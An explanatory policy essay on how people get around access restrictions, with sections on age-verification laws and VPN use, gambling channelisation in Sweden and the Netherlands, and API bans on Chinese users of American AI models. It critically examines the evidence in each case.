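In January 2023, Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial share of pornography to verify that visitors were adults. More than 20 other states passed similar laws. Pornhub, the largest such site, checked ages in Louisiana but blocked everyone in nearly all the other states with these laws. Its competitor XVideos, run from the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. A Texan who didn't want to show identification could therefore visit XVideos or reach Pornhub through a VPN.

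*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) uses Google search data to study how people responded to age-verification laws. The researchers used synthetic controls to estimate what searches would have been without the laws. In the simplest version of this method, researchers find a weighted mix of unaffected states whose searches closely matched Louisiana's before its law. If 60% of one state and 40% of another matched Louisiana throughout 2022, researchers can use the same mix in 2023 to estimate what Louisiana's searches would have been without the law. The main analysis used a related method that can handle many states adopting laws on different dates.

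| Search term | Change over three months |
|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% |
| XVideos | +48.1% |
| VPN | +23.6% |
| "Porn" | +4.3% |

The researchers published their plan in advance and got similar results from 3,200 variations of the analysis. The journal version, *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026), reports the same changes for Pornhub, XVideos and VPNs.

The 51% fall in searches for Pornhub and the 48% rise for XVideos are percentages of different totals, so they don't necessarily cancel out. If a state had 100 searches for Pornhub and 50 for XVideos, Pornhub would lose 51 searches and XVideos would gain 24.

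Searches also measure use imperfectly. Visits to the two sites rose and fell with searches for them, but people who type in a site's address leave no search. Google also doesn't report searchers' ages, so the data can't show how the laws affected teenagers, whom they were meant to protect. A Texan whose VPN runs through Colorado may count as a Coloradan, which exaggerates the fall in Texas. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, but a person needs to find a VPN only once, so the later decline doesn't mean people stopped using VPNs.

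Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, avoided several of these problems by using browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans. The company that collected the records knew where panellists lived even when they used a VPN. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 pornography sites before the restrictions:

- 50 hours were on sites that never restricted access;
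- 30 hours continued on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs;
- 10 hours moved to sites without restrictions;
- 10 hours stopped.

Even if nobody had used a VPN, half of the original viewing would have been unaffected because so many sites ignored the laws.

The two studies found similar declines in Pornhub use, with searches falling by 51% and viewing time by 54%, but they differ on what its users did next. Lang and colleagues concluded that people mainly moved to sites without age checks, whereas Brown and colleagues found that three times as much viewing continued through VPNs as moved to such sites. Brown and colleagues' browsing records are better evidence on this point because they measure time spent and can include VPN users.

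But the 30 hours are an inference, because Brown and colleagues couldn't see whether someone was using a VPN. They attributed nearly all remaining time on restricted sites to VPNs. Their panel also included only adults, 87% of the devices were desktop computers, and the records left out private browsing. They followed each state for about two months after Pornhub's withdrawal, which is too short to show whether people eventually tired of using a VPN.

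How far people will go for a substitute also depends on the product. When TikTok faced a ban in the United States, more than three million of its users reportedly moved to the Chinese app RedNote in two days, though many soon left.

### Britain's VPN figures

Britain began requiring strong age checks on pornography sites on 25 July 2025. The Independent reported estimates by Ofcom, the communications regulator, that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before that date to over 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 in November. Most of the new users seem to have soon lost interest.

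Those estimates came from the data company Apptopia, as Ofcom's *Monitoring of VPN usage under the Online Safety Act* explains. A year after the checks began, Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) replaced them with estimates from another company, Similarweb. The new estimates show daily VPN users rising from 1.2 million before the checks to 2.2 million afterwards and use remaining high, whereas the Apptopia estimates had shown the increase shrinking to about 250,000 people by November.

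The new figures cover only phone apps, so they exclude VPN use on computers. They also don't show why people use VPNs. In a separate survey, 5% of children aged 11 to 17 said they had used a VPN in the past six months to reach age-restricted content or features. The true share may be higher, since some children would not admit it.

Ofcom also estimated that daily visitors to about 21,000 adult sites fell by roughly a third after the checks began. The actual fall may be smaller, because the data exclude people who connected to a VPN before browsing. Some visitors moved to sites without checks, and 10 of the 17 Ofcom examined gained traffic. One grew from nearly 10,000 daily visitors to about 25,000.

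The regulator has had to pursue the sites that benefited from its rules. By July 2026 it had opened investigations into the providers of 88 adult services, of which 73% had added age checks or blocked British users. Yet the number of top 100 sites with checks had been falling since January, because sites without them were becoming more popular. A site that complies loses visitors as long as users can easily find one that doesn't, which gives other sites a reason to delay.

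### How much gambling stays with licensed companies?

Gambling regulators try to make licensed companies attractive enough that most people choose them over unlicensed ones. They measure success by channelisation, the share of a market's spending or play that goes to licensed companies. If residents lose €80 million to licensed casinos and €20 million to unlicensed ones, channelisation by spending is 80%.

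Sweden opened its online gambling market to licensed private companies in 2019, when channelisation, the share of gambling that takes place with licensed companies, was well below 50%. The Swedish gambling regulator estimated it at 86% for 2023, and its report *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (Spelinspektionen, 2026) put it at 85% for 2024 and 84% for 2025. Such small changes may be due to measurement error, since nobody has complete records of what Swedes spend on unlicensed sites.

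The regulator combines a survey of gamblers with estimates of website traffic. The results by type of game come from SBC News' *Sweden channelisation rate falls to 84%* (2026).

| Method, Sweden 2025 | Sports betting | Online casinos |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of gamblers | 89% | 81% |
| Website traffic | 95% | 68% |

Both methods have serious weaknesses. Survey respondents often don't know whether a site has a licence, and few of them use unlicensed sites, so a handful of answers can change the result. Traffic estimates generally leave out phone apps, which are available almost exclusively from licensed companies and provide 38% of those companies' online revenue.

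The missing apps could explain much of the difference for casinos. Suppose the 68% figure covers only websites, visits track spending, and casinos get the same 38% of revenue from apps. For every 32 units of unlicensed play, licensed casinos would then have 68 units on websites and about 42 in apps. Their true share would be 110 ÷ 142, or 77%, which is fairly close to the survey's 81%.

Some omissions have the opposite effect. The official estimate leaves out sites where people bet with virtual items from video games, although these received 35% of visits to unlicensed sites. The regulator excludes them on the grounds that many visitors come to trade items or read news.

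Licensed companies tend to report lower channelisation than the regulator does. ATG, a large Swedish betting company, estimated that the true figure could be closer to 73%, according to Parameter. Licensed companies earned 18.7 billion kronor in the competitive part of the market in 2025. Unlicensed companies would have earned about 3.6 billion kronor at 84% channelisation, but about 6.9 billion, nearly twice as much, at 73%.

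Spelinspektionen says the industry uses similar methods but makes different assumptions, which greatly affect the results. ATG benefits if a low figure persuades the government to act against its unlicensed competitors. The regulator has an interest too, since a high figure suggests its system works. Neither figure probably deserves much trust until both sides publish estimates for the same list of sites.

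The Dutch figures have a different problem, because the share of players who use only legal suppliers can be very different from the legal share of spending. About 94% of Dutch gamblers used only legal suppliers in 2025, according to the Dutch regulator (Kansspelautoriteit, 2026). But if the other 6% each lost ten times as much as each of the others, all of it on illegal sites, channelisation by spending would be only 94 ÷ (94 + 60), or 61%. The regulator's own measure by spending was falling slightly while its measure by players stayed stable.

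The two Dutch measures also rely on different data. The regulator gets its player figures from a consumer panel but estimates spending partly from the number of Google searches for gambling sites, so the spending estimate shares some weaknesses with the American search study.

### Tax, limits and enforcement

Gambling companies often argue that high taxes and strict limits drive customers to illegal sites. The Netherlands has introduced both. In October 2024, it set default limits on net deposits of €300 a month for young adults and €700 for people aged 24 and over. Customers could exceed these limits only by showing that they could afford to. It also raised the gambling tax from 30.5% of gross revenue to 34.2% in January 2025 and 37.8% in January 2026.

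Licensed online revenue fell by 18.5% in 2025, after growing by 4.9% the year before, according to Kansspelautoriteit's *Factsheet jaarverslag 2025* (2026). The timing suggests that the limits mattered more than the tax. Kansspelautoriteit's *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting* (2026), written with the finance ministry, found that revenue dropped sharply after the limits took effect and then stayed fairly stable, with no sign of a strong tax effect. It also noted that new advertising restrictions and the 2024 European football championship made the causes hard to separate.

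The tax may do more harm later by making licensed companies leave. By the time Kansspelautoriteit published *Effecten op de kansspelmarkt*, three online licence holders had announced they would leave and cited the tax as one reason. The government wanted the tax increase to raise an extra €108 million in 2025, but it collected only about €2 million more than in 2024, partly because the limits had reduced the revenue it could tax.

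The limits were meant to stop people from losing large sums quickly, so lower licensed revenue is not necessarily a failure. But the limits can reduce channelisation even if nobody moves to an illegal site. Licensed online revenue fell from €697 million in the second half of 2024 to €600 million in the first half of 2025. If illegal sites had earned €200 million in each period, channelisation would have fallen from 78% to 75%. A regulator that looked only at channelisation might abandon a rule that was protecting people.

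Sweden's gambling regulator surveyed gamblers about why they use unlicensed sites. Having joined the national self-exclusion register, which bars people from licensed sites, accounted for 13% of the reasons given. Better odds and games unavailable on the licensed market each accounted for 11%. These percentages are based on only 53 answers, so 13% is about seven. They still point to a problem, because the people who most need protection have the strongest reason to seek a supplier that doesn't provide it.

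Enforcement may help if it targets companies that serve both licensed and unlicensed gambling sites. Focus Gaming News' *ATG says progress being made against unlicensed gambling in Sweden* reports ATG's findings that 14 of the 20 most-visited unlicensed sites used the same platform suppliers as licensed companies, and that eight offered direct transactions with Swedish banks. A platform supplier with many licensed customers has a lot to lose if the regulator objects. But we can't tell from the Swedish or Dutch figures how much enforcement has raised channelisation, because prices, products and rules were changing at the same time.

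### After OpenAI cut off China

In late June 2024, OpenAI warned developers that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Within days, the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu (now Z.ai) were offering free use of their models and help moving software from OpenAI's models to their own.

The companies expected customers to switch, but their offers do not show how many did. Some developers turned to relays, and Microsoft said that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. Chinese companies had also begun a price war that May, before OpenAI's warning, so some developers would have moved to a cheaper Chinese model anyway.

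Switching is easier for some developers than for others. Many suppliers let software written for OpenAI's API work with their models after small changes, so a company that uses a model to summarise customer emails might switch in an afternoon. A company that needs a model to fix difficult bugs may find the cheaper substitute inadequate. It has more reason to keep using an American model through a relay, despite the risk of getting a degraded model.

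If American officials want to deny a Chinese company the best available model, its switch to a weaker one counts as success. But the switch may also give Chinese AI laboratories another customer, which would undermine a ban meant to keep those laboratories from growing.

When a government restricts a foreign chatbot at home, users switching to another service is less of a problem. A South Korean who loses access to DeepSeek's app can use ChatGPT or a Korean service. The Korean regulator can enforce its rules against either, so it may have little reason to object to the switch.

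### Does a ban help or slow Chinese laboratories?

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were generally some months behind the leading American ones, though the gap varied by task. For example, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 nearly matched Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. Most of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

Researchers usually measure such a gap by how many months a Chinese model takes to match an American model's score. But the same number of months can represent different gaps in ability. If the length of task the best models can complete doubles every four months, a model eight months behind can complete tasks only a quarter as long. If that length doubles every eight months, the model can complete tasks half as long.

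One argument against restricting access is that it speeds up Chinese laboratories by giving them customers, revenue and information about how people use their models. Developers who build products around a Chinese model may also stay with it after an American company lifts its ban. Even the threat of a ban can make developers prefer a Chinese supplier, because they can't be sure an American one will still serve them next year.

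The extra revenue for Chinese suppliers may be fairly modest. Suppose that a third of Anthropic's estimated $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion from rule-breaking customers came from China, and that all of those customers moved to Chinese suppliers that charged a fifth as much. Anthropic would lose $550 million to $770 million, while Chinese suppliers would gain $110 million to $154 million. That money would be useful to a laboratory, but it would be split among several companies, and only part of it would be profit. The usage data and customer loyalty might be worth more than the revenue.

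The case for restriction is that even a lead of a few months can be valuable, because software companies can use the time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers have an equally capable model. A ban may preserve some of this lead by making distillation slower and more expensive. Chinese laboratories already had strong commercial and political reasons to compete with American ones, so a ban may add little to their motivation.

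This argument is much stronger if the ban stops laboratories. The evidence so far suggests that bans affect ordinary customers more than laboratories, which can afford thousands of accounts. If a ban pushed app developers towards Alibaba while Alibaba continued to train on Claude's answers, Alibaba would gain customers and keep its source of training data. This seems a more serious objection to the present bans than the revenue argument alone.

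Researchers could use Anthropic's 2025 ownership rule to measure how many customers switch. The rule barred Chinese-owned companies in Singapore but not most other companies there. Researchers could compare the two groups' spending on Claude, Chinese models and relays before and after September 2025. They would need the companies' billing records and would have to account for Chinese-owned companies that already preferred Chinese models or hid their ownership. If the Chinese-owned companies moved most of their spending to Chinese laboratories, the argument that bans help those laboratories would become much stronger.

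To find out whether a ban slows a laboratory, researchers could compare its progress at the skills it had tried to copy with its progress at other skills. Suppose Anthropic cut off a campaign like MiniMax's, which focused on programming and software tools. If the answers MiniMax had been collecting were helping it, its later models should improve more slowly at those skills than at others. Chip controls would probably slow progress at both, so the comparison would also make it easier to separate their effect from the ban's. But MiniMax might respond by putting more of its own researchers on programming, so anyone making the comparison would also need to know how it had changed its training.
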